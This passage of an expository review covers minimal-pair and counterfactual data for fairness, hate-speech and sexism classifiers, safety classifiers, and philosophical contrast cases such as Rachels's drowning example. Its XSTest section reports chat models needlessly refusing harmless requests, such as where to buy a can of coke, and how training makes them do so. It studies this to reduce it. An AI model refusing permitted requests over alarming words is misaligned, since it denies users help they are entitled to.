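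Label-preserving pairs could themselves teach models the shortcut of treating groups alike whatever the question. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness* (2026) proposes that models fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler than working out which differences matter. Results improved across four benchmarks and ten models when the models were asked to identify the relevant differences before deciding. This suggests that the models already had some of the necessary knowledge, but it doesn't show that training on swapped pairs caused them to fall back on equal treatment.

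Automated tests can now cover many kinds of swap. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) generates prompt pairs from 1,508 combinations of a topic, a disadvantaged group and an advantaged one. Interpreting the differences between a model's responses is harder. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), models refused jokes up to 67.5% more often when the teller belonged to a privileged group. The study classifies this as unfair, but someone who thinks the teller's social position affects how harmful a joke is could defend at least some of the difference.

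Hiring is a clearer case because two equally qualified candidates should normally have the same chance of an interview. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working when prompts included details such as a company's name, its culture and strict selection rules, and interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. Neutralising patterns in the models' internal activity that correlated with race and gender kept the difference below 2.5%.

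In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) train models directly on swapped prompts. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer, following a policy they developed with domain experts. They found that ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained to write answers that a reward model scores highly, improved answers overall but widened the quality gap between groups. This method compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so it never penalises a gap between the answers to the two prompts in a pair.

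For pairs where the group should not matter, Demir and colleagues penalise the squared difference between the average scores of the two sets of answers. This resembles Garg and colleagues' penalty, but the scores come from a reward model that is trained only to rank answers to the same prompt, so scores for different prompts may not share a scale. The reward model they used also scored the same answer higher when the prompt described a white or male person. One version of their method therefore takes the answers written for a man, changes the gendered words to refer to a woman, and scores them under the woman's prompt alongside the answers written for her, then does the same in the other direction. Demir and colleagues report that their methods reduced the differences between groups without lowering overall quality, and that the models still adapted their answers when race or gender was relevant.

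## Harmful language: better transfer and more false alarms

Swapping the group named in a text while keeping the label teaches a model that the group should not affect the verdict. Label-changing edits for sexism and hate speech often teach it that the group should matter, because replacing the group is one of the easiest ways to make an abusive sentence harmless. Models trained on label-changing edits find more abuse in posts from new sources, but they usually also flag more harmless posts that mention women or minorities.

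### Two datasets

Samory and colleagues used psychologists' questionnaires on sexist attitudes to derive four kinds of sexist content: rules about how women or men should behave, stereotypes, defences of inequality, and denials that inequality exists. They also counted a message as sexist if its phrasing attacked someone because of their sex. Five crowd workers labelled each message, and it counted as sexist if at least three of them agreed that it was. Only 461 of 1,356 tweets from two earlier sexism collections met this standard.

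Crowd workers then rewrote sexist messages to remove the sexism, producing about 2,200 edits of 1,300 messages. Nobody rewrote non-sexist messages to make them sexist. For training, Samory and colleagues replaced half of the non-sexist examples with these edits and kept the dataset the same size.

In each of four rounds, Vidgen and colleagues had 20 trained annotators write texts intended to fool the current classifier, a RoBERTa model, and then trained a new one with the added data. From the second round on, half of the new entries were edits of the other half, some changing hateful text to non-hateful and others the reverse. The finished dataset has 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. The researchers banned templates after the second round because some annotators had written many sentences that differed only in the group they insulted, which made them easy to classify. Classifiers also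 performed substantially worse on text by annotators whose writing was not in the training data, so the researchers kept some annotators' work out of training for all later evaluations.

The direction of editing determines which shortcuts the pairs can cancel. When editors turn sexist messages into harmless ones and vice versa, the words they leave unchanged appear under both labels. If they edit only the sexist messages, this is true only of words in those messages. A word that happens to be common in harmless messages keeps much of its association with the harmless label, because nobody rewrites those messages as sexist ones.

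One-way editing can also leave traces that a model uses as a shortcut. If crowd workers rewrote many of the harmless examples and none of the sexist ones, a model can learn that awkwardly rewritten sentences are harmless. Samory and colleagues reduced this risk by drawing half of the harmless examples from ordinary messages.

### HateCheck: harmless sentences that look hateful

Ordinary test data contain few harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck* to supply them, after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. It has 3,728 short texts in 29 tests. Eighteen tests cover different expressions of hate, and the other eleven contain harmless texts, each written as a minimal contrast to a hateful one. For example, "I love immigrants" contrasts with "I hate immigrants".

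Five trained annotators checked each text, and the researchers kept only texts for which at least four agreed with the intended label. They left out humour because whether a joke is hateful depends on values that people don't share. A high score therefore shows that a model handles clear cases, but is weak evidence of how it handles disputed ones.

The classifiers Röttger and colleagues tested in 2020 did badly on the harmless contrasts. Perspective, a commercial toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, recognised 98.6% of explicit statements of hatred. But it correctly passed only 3.8% of negated attacks, such as a statement that no member of some group deserves to die, and 15.6% of replies that quote hate to condemn it. SiftNinja, another commercial product, passed 96.2% of the negated attacks but caught only 7.9% of the explicit hatred, so it did well on harmless texts mainly because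 it flagged very little. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) applies the same design to ten languages.

Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for Vidgen and colleagues' first model to 95% for their last. The second model classified 91% of hateful texts correctly but only 67% of harmless ones, fewer than the first model. Its new training data came from the first round, which had no edits and was 65% hateful. The last model, whose data included two rounds of edits, classified 93% of harmless texts correctly.

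This sequence suggests that the pairs helped, but the later rounds were also balanced between hateful and harmless texts, and annotators in the third were asked for more realistic texts. Vidgen and colleagues did not train a model without the edits for comparison. The test was also not fully independent of the training data, because annotators in the second round worked from a list of known weaknesses in hate speech classifiers, many of which HateCheck also tests.

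### Better on new sources, worse on old ones

In their 2021 study, Sen and colleagues isolated the effect of the edits by replacing part of the original data with them, so that the training sets with and without edits were the same size. Edits made up half of the hate speech data and a quarter of the sexism data. The test sets contained no edited texts.

The table gives macro F1, the average of a model's F1 scores for harmful and harmless texts. Each F1 score combines how many of those texts the model finds with how often it is right when it applies that label. The word-based classifier gives each word a fixed weight.

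| Model and task | In-domain, originals | In-domain, with edits | Out-of-domain, originals | Out-of-domain, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| BERT, hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Word-based, sexism | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Word-based, hate speech | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

The pattern matches the linear model, in which cancelling a shortcut lowers accuracy on familiar data and raises it on other data. BERT's gain of 0.10 for sexism is large given that the dataset stayed the same size, and the gain of 0.03 for hate speech is modest.

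The word weights help explain why the in-domain scores fell. In the word-based classifier trained on original hate speech entries, the strongest sign of hate was "love", and the strongest sign of a harmless text was a common swear word, probably because annotators were trying to fool a classifier that expected the reverse. Relying on these words works well on more entries by the same annotators but badly on ordinary tweets. After training with edits, neither word was among the twenty strongest signs for its label.

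The word-based classifiers got steadily worse in-domain as the share of edits grew. Out-of-domain, they improved at first, did best with equal shares of edits and originals, and then declined.

Samory and colleagues ran a harder out-of-domain test on the questionnaire statements themselves, which psychologists wrote in neutral language. A BERT model trained on data from all their sources scored 0.60 on these statements, and 0.63 when the training data included edits. Even a model trained on other questionnaire statements reached only 0.72, so neutral phrasing makes sexism hard to detect with or without edited pairs.

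### What a swapped group word teaches

Sen and colleagues also asked which edits helped most. Some edits directly target what the classifier is supposed to detect, by changing a gender word in a sexist message or an identity word in a hateful one. Others, such as adding "not" or a hedge like "maybe", would work for many tasks. They used word lists to sort the edits into these types, and a manual check of 100 pairs found that 89 were sorted correctly. Most of the sexism edits involved a gender word, while the hate speech edits were more varied, with 23% involving an identity word and 55% a word of positive or negative feeling.

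For sexism, edits to gender words improved BERT's out-of-domain scores more than general edits did. For hate speech, an equal mixture of the two types worked better than either alone.

A single pair shows what a word-based classifier learns from changing the group. When "Females should not commentate on sport" becomes "AI should not commentate on sport", the shared words contribute equally to both scores, so the difference is

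score(original) − score(edit) = w(females) − w(AI)

A model that weights each word separately can label both sentences correctly only by giving "females" a much higher weight than "AI". It correctly learns from the pair that "sport" is not sexist, but it also learns that "females" is. The offence comes from combining a group with a prohibition, which separate word weights can't represent. BERT can represent the combination, but it doesn't need to for this pair, because the group word alone distinguishes the two sentences.

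A model learns something different from an edit that keeps the group word. In the earlier example comparing women with men, changing "smart" to "tall" makes those words the only difference between the two sentences and adds a harmless sentence about women to the training data.

The balance between these two kinds of edit determines how strongly a gender word counts as evidence of sexism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 of 100 sexist messages and 40 of 100 harmless ones contain a gender word. Half of the harmless messages are then replaced with edits of 50 sexist messages, 45 of which contain a gender word. The last column shows the share of sexist messages that contain a gender word divided by the share of harmless ones that do. This ratio is the factor by which the word raises the odds of a "sexist" verdict if other features are independent of it.

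| Harmless half of the training data | Harmless messages with a gender word | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 40 of 100 | 2.25 times |
| Half replaced, with 10 of 45 edits keeping the word | 30 of 100 | 3 times |
| Half replaced, with all 45 edits keeping the word | 65 of 100 | 1.4 times |

So the same number of edits can strengthen or weaken the association between group words and the hateful label. Two-way editing doesn't guarantee a better result, because an editor who makes a harmless sentence hateful by inserting a minority as its target also strengthens that association.

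The weights for sexism moved as predicted in the second row of the table. In Sen and colleagues' word-based classifier, the weight of "women" rose from 3.67 to 6.08 when edits replaced some of the originals, while "football" fell from 2.98 to 1.25. The pairs weakened a real shortcut, which came from tweets about women commentating on football, but also made the classifier more likely to flag any message containing "women". "People" became a stronger sign of a harmless message (−1.97 to −3.37), and "person", "adults" and "grownups" became signs of one too, presumably because editors used them in place of "women" and "girls". The weight of "love" barely changed, from −2.28 to −2.34, as we would expect if one-way editing doesn't affect shortcuts in the harmless messages.

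Sen and colleagues classed gender words as relevant features, so the heavier weight on "women" counted as an improvement by their measure. But a gender word, like "not" in a film review, contributes to the verdict without settling it. Gender words appear in most sexist messages, though most messages that contain them are not sexist. Sen and colleagues warned in the same 2021 study that giving identity words more weight could lead a model to flag people who report abuse.

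### More false alarms

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested for this in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*. They used the out-of-domain posts from the earlier study that contained a gender word, for sexism, or an identity word, for hate speech. They also used HateCheck, restricted to texts about women for the sexism models. The table shows BERT's results. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts the model flagged, and missed texts are harmful texts it did not flag.

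| Task and test | False positives, originals | False positives, with edits | Missed, originals | Missed, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, posts with gender words | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Hate speech, posts with identity words | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |

In the first three rows, models trained with edits missed fewer harmful texts but raised more false alarms. On posts with gender words, the gap between the share of sexist posts flagged and the share of harmless posts flagged grew from 20 to 30 points, so the models were not just flagging more of everything. But the study compares each model at a single threshold, so we can't tell whether the model trained on originals would have found as much sexism with as few false alarms if it had been set to flag more posts.

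Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common sexism is. In the test set, 53% of posts were sexist, and training with edits reduced the total number of errors. Suppose that only 50 of every 1,000 posts with a gender word are sexist. The model trained on originals would catch 18 of them and wrongly flag 152 harmless posts, while the model trained with edits would catch about 34 and wrongly flag about 352. The edits would therefore catch about 16 more sexist posts but add about 200 false alarms, many of them for posts by or about women. Sen and colleagues worry most about people who describe abuse they have suffered, and cite evidence that platforms already delete activists' posts for this reason.

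Hate speech on HateCheck is the exception. False positives fell from 24% to 8%, and missed texts fell too. Among the cases that only the model trained with edits got right, Sen and colleagues found many positive statements about minorities, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". More than half of the hate speech edits change a word of feeling, so the training data contain many pairs in which the group stays the same and the feeling reverses, which is the contrast between "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants". But the word-based classifier's false positives on the same test rose from 45% to 50%, perhaps because it can't learn that a feeling and a group matter in combination.

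The exception deserves limited weight because the hate speech data and HateCheck target similar weaknesses, and two researchers worked on both. On real tweets about immigrants and women, the same model's false positives rose by seven points.

Mixing edit types reduced false positives in some tests. Sen and colleagues trained more models on data that was 20% edits, which were either all changes to group words, all general, or half of each. On HateCheck, BERT models trained on group-word edits had the highest false positive rate for both tasks. For hate speech, the mixture lowered that rate without lowering F1. The ranking was less clear on the out-of-domain posts. On in-domain posts with gender words, the false positive rate for sexism was 29% with group-word edits and 25% with the mixture, a difference of about 15 posts.

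False positives on real posts rose more for sexism (21 points) than for hate speech (seven points). The sexism edits ran in one direction and mostly changed gender words, while the hate speech edits ran in both directions and were more varied. Either difference could explain the gap, and no experiment has separated them, though a fairly simple one could. Editors would leave the group word in place in some share of the edits, and researchers would measure false positives as that share grows.

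### XSTest and needless refusals

A chat model faces a similar judgment when it decides whether to answer a request, and it can make the same mistake. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTest* to measure this. The suite has 250 harmless questions that use alarming words, and 200 harmful questions made from them by minimal edits. For example, asking how to kill a Python process (a running program) is harmless, but asking how to kill a person is not. The harmless questions fall into ten kinds, including questions that use figures of speech or words with two meanings, and questions about video games, definitions or historical events.

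The models tested in 2023 differed widely in how often they refused harmless questions. With its original standing instructions, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. Its refusals included a question about where to buy a can of coke. Without those instructions, it fully refused 14%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the harmless questions and refused all but one of the harmful ones. Mistral's 7B model refused almost none of the harmless questions, but it also answered very harmful ones, which a test with only harmless questions would not have shown.

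Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models had become too sensitive to particular words. Those models are now old, but a more recent experiment shows directly how training can cause this error. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trains models on 256 harmful requests that contain one of five words: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". In each version of the data, the roughly 51 responses to requests with one chosen word include an explicit refusal, while the other responses give only the reasons for concern. Models trained this way answered fewer harmless questions that contained the chosen word, but their behaviour on the other four words changed little.

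Every request in that training set was harmful, so it contained no request with the word "kill" that a model should answer, such as *XSTest*'s question about how to kill a Python process. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) also attributes needless refusals to wording that harmless requests share with harmful training examples.

### Paired requests in current safety classifiers

Developers now use look-alike requests for training as well as testing, though language models write most of them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, describes a classifier that checks requests before they reach a chat model. The company wrote a detailed policy and had language models generate harmful requests for each part of it, along with harmless counterparts that share their topic and use similar vocabulary. For instance, a request for help with arson has a counterpart about how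 investigators detect it. The corpus has about 1.26 million requests: 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17% are everyday requests.

These counterparts change the purpose of a request and often much of its wording, so they are not strictly minimal pairs. But because they keep the alarming word and change the intent, they avoid the main weakness of the sexism edits.

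Across seven benchmarks, the 0.8-billion-parameter version of HaloGuard wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless requests on average and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The four-billion-parameter version lowered the false positive rate to 3.5%. The smaller version had an average F1 of 90.9, higher than any other open classifier in the comparison, including models about thirty times its size. The report attributes much of this performance to the paired requests, but its main results do not separate their effect from those of the detailed policy, the amount of data and the everyday requests. Some of the benchmarks are also not fully out-of-domain, because the developers modeled their own requests on the training portions of several of them.

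An early version of HaloGuard's training data included translations of the harmful requests but not of the harmless ones. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers fixed this by translating both members of each pair. The cause was the same as with one-way edits for sexism, except that the label was tied to a script instead of a gender word.

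*Disarming Strategic Text* (Meisheri, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) rewrites only the offending passage of a text. Several language models must agree on which passage breaks the rules, another step rewrites it to comply, and the method keeps the rewrite only if a further check confirms that the label has changed. On real advertisements and toxic comments, adding these rewrites raised the area under the precision–recall curve by up to 6.3 points. This measure summarises performance over all thresholds, so a model can't improve it merely by flagging more or less. The benefit peaked at a certain share of rewrites, which differed between tasks, much as the word-based classifiers of 2021 did best with a limited share of edits.

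*SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to pictures. It used image-editing software to make unsafe pictures safe with as little change as possible, producing 1,510 pairs. The edits go only from unsafe to safe because an unsafe picture usually has a single unsafe element, such as a weapon, whereas a safe picture could become unsafe in many ways. An automatic check rejected 72% of the edits, and human reviewers rejected 23% of the rest. None of the eight models tested classified more than 76% of the pictures correctly, even when given the safety policy, and the most common error was to call both pictures in a pair safe. Training small classifiers on the pairs helped them learn from fewer examples. As with the sexism data, though, every edited picture is a safe one, so a classifier could partly learn to recognise the editing software.

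Some developers of chat models balance the training data without matching individual requests. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and takes a tenth of the harmless ones from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. The OR-Bench requests use alarming words in harmless settings, but unlike requests in minimal pairs, they aren't matched with harmful requests that are otherwise the same.

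Reducing needless refusals can also make a model answer more harmful requests, so developers have to measure both. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested several remedies on four Llama models, and every one increased the share of both harmless and unsafe requests the models answered. The increase in unsafe requests answered was smaller for Llama 3.1 than for earlier models. These remedies worked on finished models and did not involve training on pairs, so the results don't show whether paired training has the same effect. HaloGuard's larger version raised fewer false alarms than its smaller one, but most of the studies of chat models describe their training data without testing a version that lacks the look-alikes, so they don't show how much the pairs contribute.

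## Moral judgments: what a single pair can show

The word "kill" should affect how a model answers a question about a person but not one about a Python process. Moral philosophers face a similar problem when they ask whether a factor matters in itself. They were comparing matched cases decades before Kaushik and colleagues had people edit film reviews, and they disagree about how much a single pair can prove. None of them was writing about training data, so applying their arguments to it is an inference.

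### Two drownings

In 1973 the American Medical Association condemned mercy killing but allowed patients and their families to stop extraordinary treatment when death was imminent. In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Rachels (1975) argued that this policy rests on the belief that killing is worse in itself than letting die. He tested the belief with two cases.

Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies. He drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he enters the bathroom the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands ready to push the boy's head back under, but doesn't need to, and watches him drown.

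The argument has three premises, though Rachels leaves the last one unstated:

1. The two cases differ only in that Smith kills the boy and Jones lets him die.
2. Smith behaves no worse than Jones.
3. A factor that makes no moral difference in one pair of otherwise identical cases makes none in any such pair.
4. Therefore killing is not worse in itself than letting die.

For the second premise, Rachels points out that both men had the same motive and aim, and that nobody would accept "I only let him die" as a defence. He then applies the conclusion to medicine, arguing that a doctor who lets a patient die for humane reasons is in the same moral position as one who gives a lethal injection for humane reasons.

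Rachels also explains why people think otherwise, and machine learning researchers would call what he describes a shortcut. He says the killings people hear about are mostly murders with bad motives, while the cases of letting die mostly involve doctors with humane ones. People therefore learn to think killing is worse than letting die, although the motive accounts for the difference. If he is right, killing is the spurious feature, motive is the relevant one, and the drowning cases are a minimal pair whose edit preserves the label.

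### Does a factor always count the same way?

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, attacked the premise that a factor with no effect in one pair has none anywhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (2002), he argued that it assumes an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor. A small formula shows what follows from this assumption. Let K be 1 if someone kills and 0 if they let die, and let M be 1 for a selfish motive and 0 for a humane one. If the factors simply add up,

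wrongness = a·K + b·M

Changing K then changes the wrongness by a, whatever the motive. If Smith and Jones are equally bad, a is zero, and killing is no worse for the doctor either. But suppose the two factors also interact:

wrongness = a·K + b·M + c·K·M

Killing now adds a + c when the motive is selfish and a when it is humane. The drowning cases show only that a + c = 0, which is also true if a is 2 and c is −2. A humane killing would then be worse than humanely letting someone die, as the medical association's policy implies.

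A second pair with humane motives would show the effect of killing when the motives are humane, but other circumstances might also change that effect. If n circumstances can each be present or absent, killing could have a different effect in each of the 2ⁿ combinations. Ten circumstances would require 1,024 pairs unless we have some reason to expect similar effects in many of the combinations.

Kagan also asks why the factors should add up rather than, for instance, multiply. His other objection is that someone could write an equally good pair in which killing does seem worse. If one pair could prove a general claim, the two pairs together would prove both that killing is worse than letting die and that it isn't.

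Hill's *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology* offers a minimal pair on killing and letting die. In the first case, Jones is about to kill his young cousin with a gentle but deadly gas when he notices that an accidental leak will do it for him, so he does nothing. In the second, he repairs the leak and then releases his own gas. Hill finds the killing at least a bit worse. But the Jones who repairs the leak also seems more determined to kill the child himself. Hill replies that this determination is worse only because killing is worse than letting die. That reply is plausible, but the pair can't settle why the determination is worse.

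In *Action, Omission, and the Stringency of Duties* (1994), the philosopher Frances Kamm considers another way a drowning pair might mislead. A bad intention could make both acts seem so terrible that we miss a real difference between them. She therefore proposes a more sensitive test, in which the child is still alive after the attempted killing or the refusal to help, and saving it would impose a loss on the person responsible. Kamm thinks we could require the would-be killer to accept a loss at least as large as the one she threatened to impose, but could not ask as much of the person who merely failed to help. She concludes that even the original drowning cases differ in wrongness, so she rejects Rachels's second premise too.

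The same thing could happen in a dataset. If annotators can choose only "wrong" or "not wrong", Smith and Jones get the same label, and an annotator who agrees with Kamm can't record the difference.

Kamm later argued that even when everything else is equal, "a property can behave differently in one context than in another" (quoted in Norcross 2008, *Off Her Trolley?*). Her 1994 article suggests how this could work for killing. Most killers take life that the victim would have had without their help, whereas someone who lets a person die withholds only life that their help would have provided. But a person who poisons someone she is keeping alive also takes only life that depends on her help. Kamm thinks this killing has practically the same moral weight as letting the person die. In the formula, the victim's independence from the killer would then be the circumstance that interacts with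 killing.

Jonathan Dancy goes further with holism about reasons, the view that the same consideration may count for an act in one case, against it in another, and not at all in a third. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he gives the example of a law that interferes in private life. An act's illegality is usually a reason not to do it, but here it could be a reason to do it, as a protest. The same encyclopedia's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose humour is sometimes a reason to make it and sometimes a reason to keep quiet.

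Comparisons can still be useful under holism. Dancy accepts that a simpler case can inform a judgment about a harder one, but it shows us "not how things must be here, but how they might very well be." Holism also allows that some considerations might happen to count the same way in every case, but we can't assume that a particular consideration does so because it did once.

### In defence of contrast cases

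Norcross thinks this objection is too easy to make. Any two matched cases share many features, and a critic can always suggest that the result depends on one of them. Smith and Jones are both in bathrooms, but nobody thinks the conclusion applies only to bathrooms. The critic has to explain why the difference between killing and letting die should matter when the motive is humane but not when it is selfish. This takes more than showing that motive itself matters, because the critic's claim is that motive changes the importance of that difference.

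Kamm's point about independence is the kind of explanation Norcross asks for, but he has a second reply. If she is right, the morally relevant factor is whether the victim loses something he had independently, and "killing" is only a rough label for cases where he usually does. Norcross compares this to his grandfather's belief that a pint of Guinness a day is good for you. If the belief is true, the relevant difference is between a pint and a smaller amount, not between a pint and a glass, since a glass can also hold a pint.

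He also doubts that Kamm's properties separate killing from letting die, because every murder victim needed the killer's "help" in the sense that the killer could have refrained. In *Responses to Commentators on Intricate Ethics*, Kamm (2008) answers that a killer can help in this way only after posing the threat.

The comparison with Guinness suggests a practical check for people who build datasets. If the same edit changes the verdict in some texts but not in others, the feature they have named may be several features. For example, the sexism edits that replaced a gender word also removed the target of a prohibition or an insult.

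In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Brown (2020) argues that Kagan blames additivity for a mistake that comes from adding carelessly. Brown's example is a view inspired by Kant, on which it is better for virtuous people to be happy and for vicious people to be unhappy.

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 3 | 1 |
| Vicious | −2 | 0 |

Happiness raises the value by 2 in the first row and lowers it by 2 in the second, so no fixed value for happiness fits both. What Brown calls naive additivity requires one, because it says that for any two propositions X and Y,

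v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y)

But this rule is absurd whatever we think of Kant. If Y is simply X again, it gives v(X) = 2v(X), so everything has a value of zero. The error is counting overlapping parts twice. Brown's corrected rule is

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y)

Its last term covers only the part of "X and Y" that doesn't overlap with X. This rule is compatible with the Kantian view, and Brown shows that it barely restricts the values of complete situations.

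This preserves additivity but not Rachels's argument, because under the corrected rule happiness can contribute differently in each row. An additive classifier can likewise reproduce the table if it has a separate feature for being both vicious and happy. Starting from 1 for someone virtuous and unhappy, it would add 2 for happiness, subtract 1 for vice, and subtract another 4 for the combination. A neural network can learn such a feature, but it needs examples that show when the combination matters.

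Other philosophers defend the method. *Killing, letting die and the bare difference argument* (1996) accepts both Rachels's argument and his conclusion. Hill also accepts the method but thinks it supports the opposite conclusion. He argues that people's judgments become unreliable when a case draws attention to luck. For example, two equally drunk drivers mount the kerb, and one hits a family while the other hits nobody. People usually judge the first driver more harshly, but less so when someone stresses that only luck separated the two. Hill thinks the same effect hides a real moral difference between killing and letting die in cases where chance determines who does which.

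He finds less convincing Rachels's explanation that people think badly of killing because of the cases they hear about. The news may concentrate on killings because people already think they are worse. The correlation Rachels describes fits either explanation, so it cannot show by itself that the judgment is a shortcut.

Hill also defines a minimal pair more carefully. Two people who differ in whether they kill may unavoidably differ in character too, and if so, no pair differs in exactly one way. He suggests requiring instead that any further differences result from the one being tested. People who edit text need the same allowance. The workers who rewrote passages for PANDA, for example, needed it when a new name required new pronouns.

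### The same edit in more than one context

The objections of Kagan and Dancy apply differently to the two kinds of edit. If a label-changing edit reverses a verdict, the changed feature matters in at least one context, which a holist can accept. The feature doesn't matter in a given context if a label-preserving edit leaves the verdict there unchanged. Rachels and anyone who demands counterfactual invariance need the further claim that it never matters, but each swapped pair tests that claim in only one text.

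After training, a model applies what it learned from the pair to new texts, and how broadly it does so depends on the model. A word-based classifier treats a word the same way in every context, so it makes the additive assumption by design. The obvious remedy is to make the same edit in several contexts, including some where it should affect the judgment and some where it shouldn't.

In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) present a dataset of circumstances that make an action more or less acceptable. They call a moral judgment defeasible if further information can strengthen or weaken it. For example, setting a fire becomes more acceptable "at a BBQ" and less acceptable "to get revenge". Knowing where someone lives is fine if the purpose is to help a person in need, but not if it is to spy on them. Only the circumstance changes in each pair, so a model can't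 tell from the action alone which way the judgment moves.

Camping presumably makes a fire more acceptable, and a field of dry grass makes it less acceptable because the fire could get out of control. The dataset's design also allows some circumstances to be combined, as in "when you're camping in a field of dry grass". Here camping does little to excuse the fire, so adding a fixed bonus for camping and a fixed penalty for dry grass might not give the right answer.

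The actions come from Social-Chem-101, a collection of everyday rules written by crowd workers, such as "It's dangerous to set a fire." Rao and colleagues used language models rather than people to write the circumstances. GPT-3 wrote the first batch, with a reason for each circumstance's effect, and a filter model trained on human ratings of 20,000 circumstances removed the low-quality ones. The researchers trained a smaller model on the rest, had it write more, and repeated the process. A separate program removed circumstances that meant the same as others for the same action.

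The dataset covers 115,000 actions with 578,000 circumstances, of which 266,000 are labeled as making the action more acceptable and 312,000 as making it less acceptable. Human raters judged 85.9% of a sample of 1,000 circumstances valid, along with 98.5% of the accompanying reasons. About one in seven of the sampled circumstances therefore did not have the labeled effect.

GPT-3's first answers were valid 56% of the time, compared with 71% for the last model that Rao and colleagues trained. Raters also recorded whether a valid circumstance changed the moral judgment significantly or slightly, and the scores count a slight change as half a significant one. Those scores imply that about 18% of GPT-3's circumstances made a significant difference, compared with 41% for the final model. A high validity rate can therefore include many circumstances that change the judgment only slightly.

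The label on these pairs means something different from the label in CAD. A circumstance that makes an act "less acceptable" need not make it wrong, so the edit may shift a judgment without reversing it. This avoids some of the coarseness of a yes-or-no label, but it doesn't show whether the act is acceptable after the edit. The human ratings measure how well models write circumstances, not whether a classifier trained on this data would make better moral judgments.

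The ETHICS dataset, which *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* introduced in 2020, uses closely matched moral scenarios mainly to test models. For some of its tasks, a model gets credit only if it judges every scenario in a group correctly, much as in the contrast sets of Gardner and colleagues. If its errors were independent, a model that judged 90% of scenarios correctly would get credit for only 66% of groups of four. The rule penalises a model that responds to a morally loaded word without accounting for how the rest of the scenario affects it.

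Group scoring also magnifies disagreement over the labels. Under the same assumption, someone who disagrees with one label in twenty would fail about 19% of groups of four, even if all their judgments were reasonable.

### Whose verdict changes?

An edited pair records one person's view of what would change a judgment. Philosophers who write contrast cases often record only their own view too. Kamm recommends that readers examine their own judgments about cases and does not think surveying everyone's would achieve as much. Norcross replies that he asked many students, colleagues, friends and relatives, and found nobody who shares some of the judgments her arguments depend on. Even the drowning cases, which Rachels expected to be uncontroversial, divide specialists.

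Norcross also tried several cases on his classes. One, from the philosopher Peter Unger, involves a runaway trolley heading for six people. The bystander has four options:

- do nothing;
- divert the trolley towards three other people;
- stop it with a second trolley, killing the two passengers on board;
- stop it by steering a large man on motorised roller skates into its path, killing him.

Norcross sent a random half of each class out of the room and gave the rest this version. Between 75% and 85% said it was permissible to use the large man. He then brought the others back and gave them a version with only the first and last options. In all but one class, 65% to 75% said that using the man was not permissible; in the remaining class, a slight majority said it was. Yet when he asked each half whether the two middle options made a moral difference, everyone said no.

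By the students' own account, removing those options was a label-preserving edit, but it reversed the majority verdict. These were informal classroom polls by a philosopher with a stake in the dispute, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The shift was still strikingly large, and because the students were split at random, differences between them are unlikely to explain it.

The editor of a minimal pair sees both versions and may believe that a change makes no difference, but separate readers who each see only one version may still judge them differently. A sensible check would be to give the original and the edit to different annotators without telling them which label the editor intended.

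Showing both versions to the same person creates another problem. Norcross found that more than 95% of his students approved of diverting a trolley from five people to one when he presented that case first. A much smaller majority approved when he first asked about killing a healthy man to give his organs to five patients. Having just judged the original text could likewise change an annotator's verdict on the edited one.

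Dataset builders often reduce several judgments to one label. Rao and colleagues had three crowd workers rate each circumstance used to train their filter and took the majority view. For the test data, they kept only circumstances on which all three agreed. This gives cleaner test labels, but it means the filter's high accuracy was measured only on undisputed cases. *HateCheck* similarly excluded disputed texts.

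An alternative is to keep every annotator's verdict on both versions. Suppose 80% of people accept an act in the original and 30% accept it after an edit, roughly as in Norcross's classes. The majority label would change from "permissible" to "not permissible", just as it would if the edit had moved the share only from 55% to 45%. A model trained on the individual verdicts should instead learn the drop from 80% to 30%, because the usual training loss is lowest when the model's predicted probabilities match the shares.

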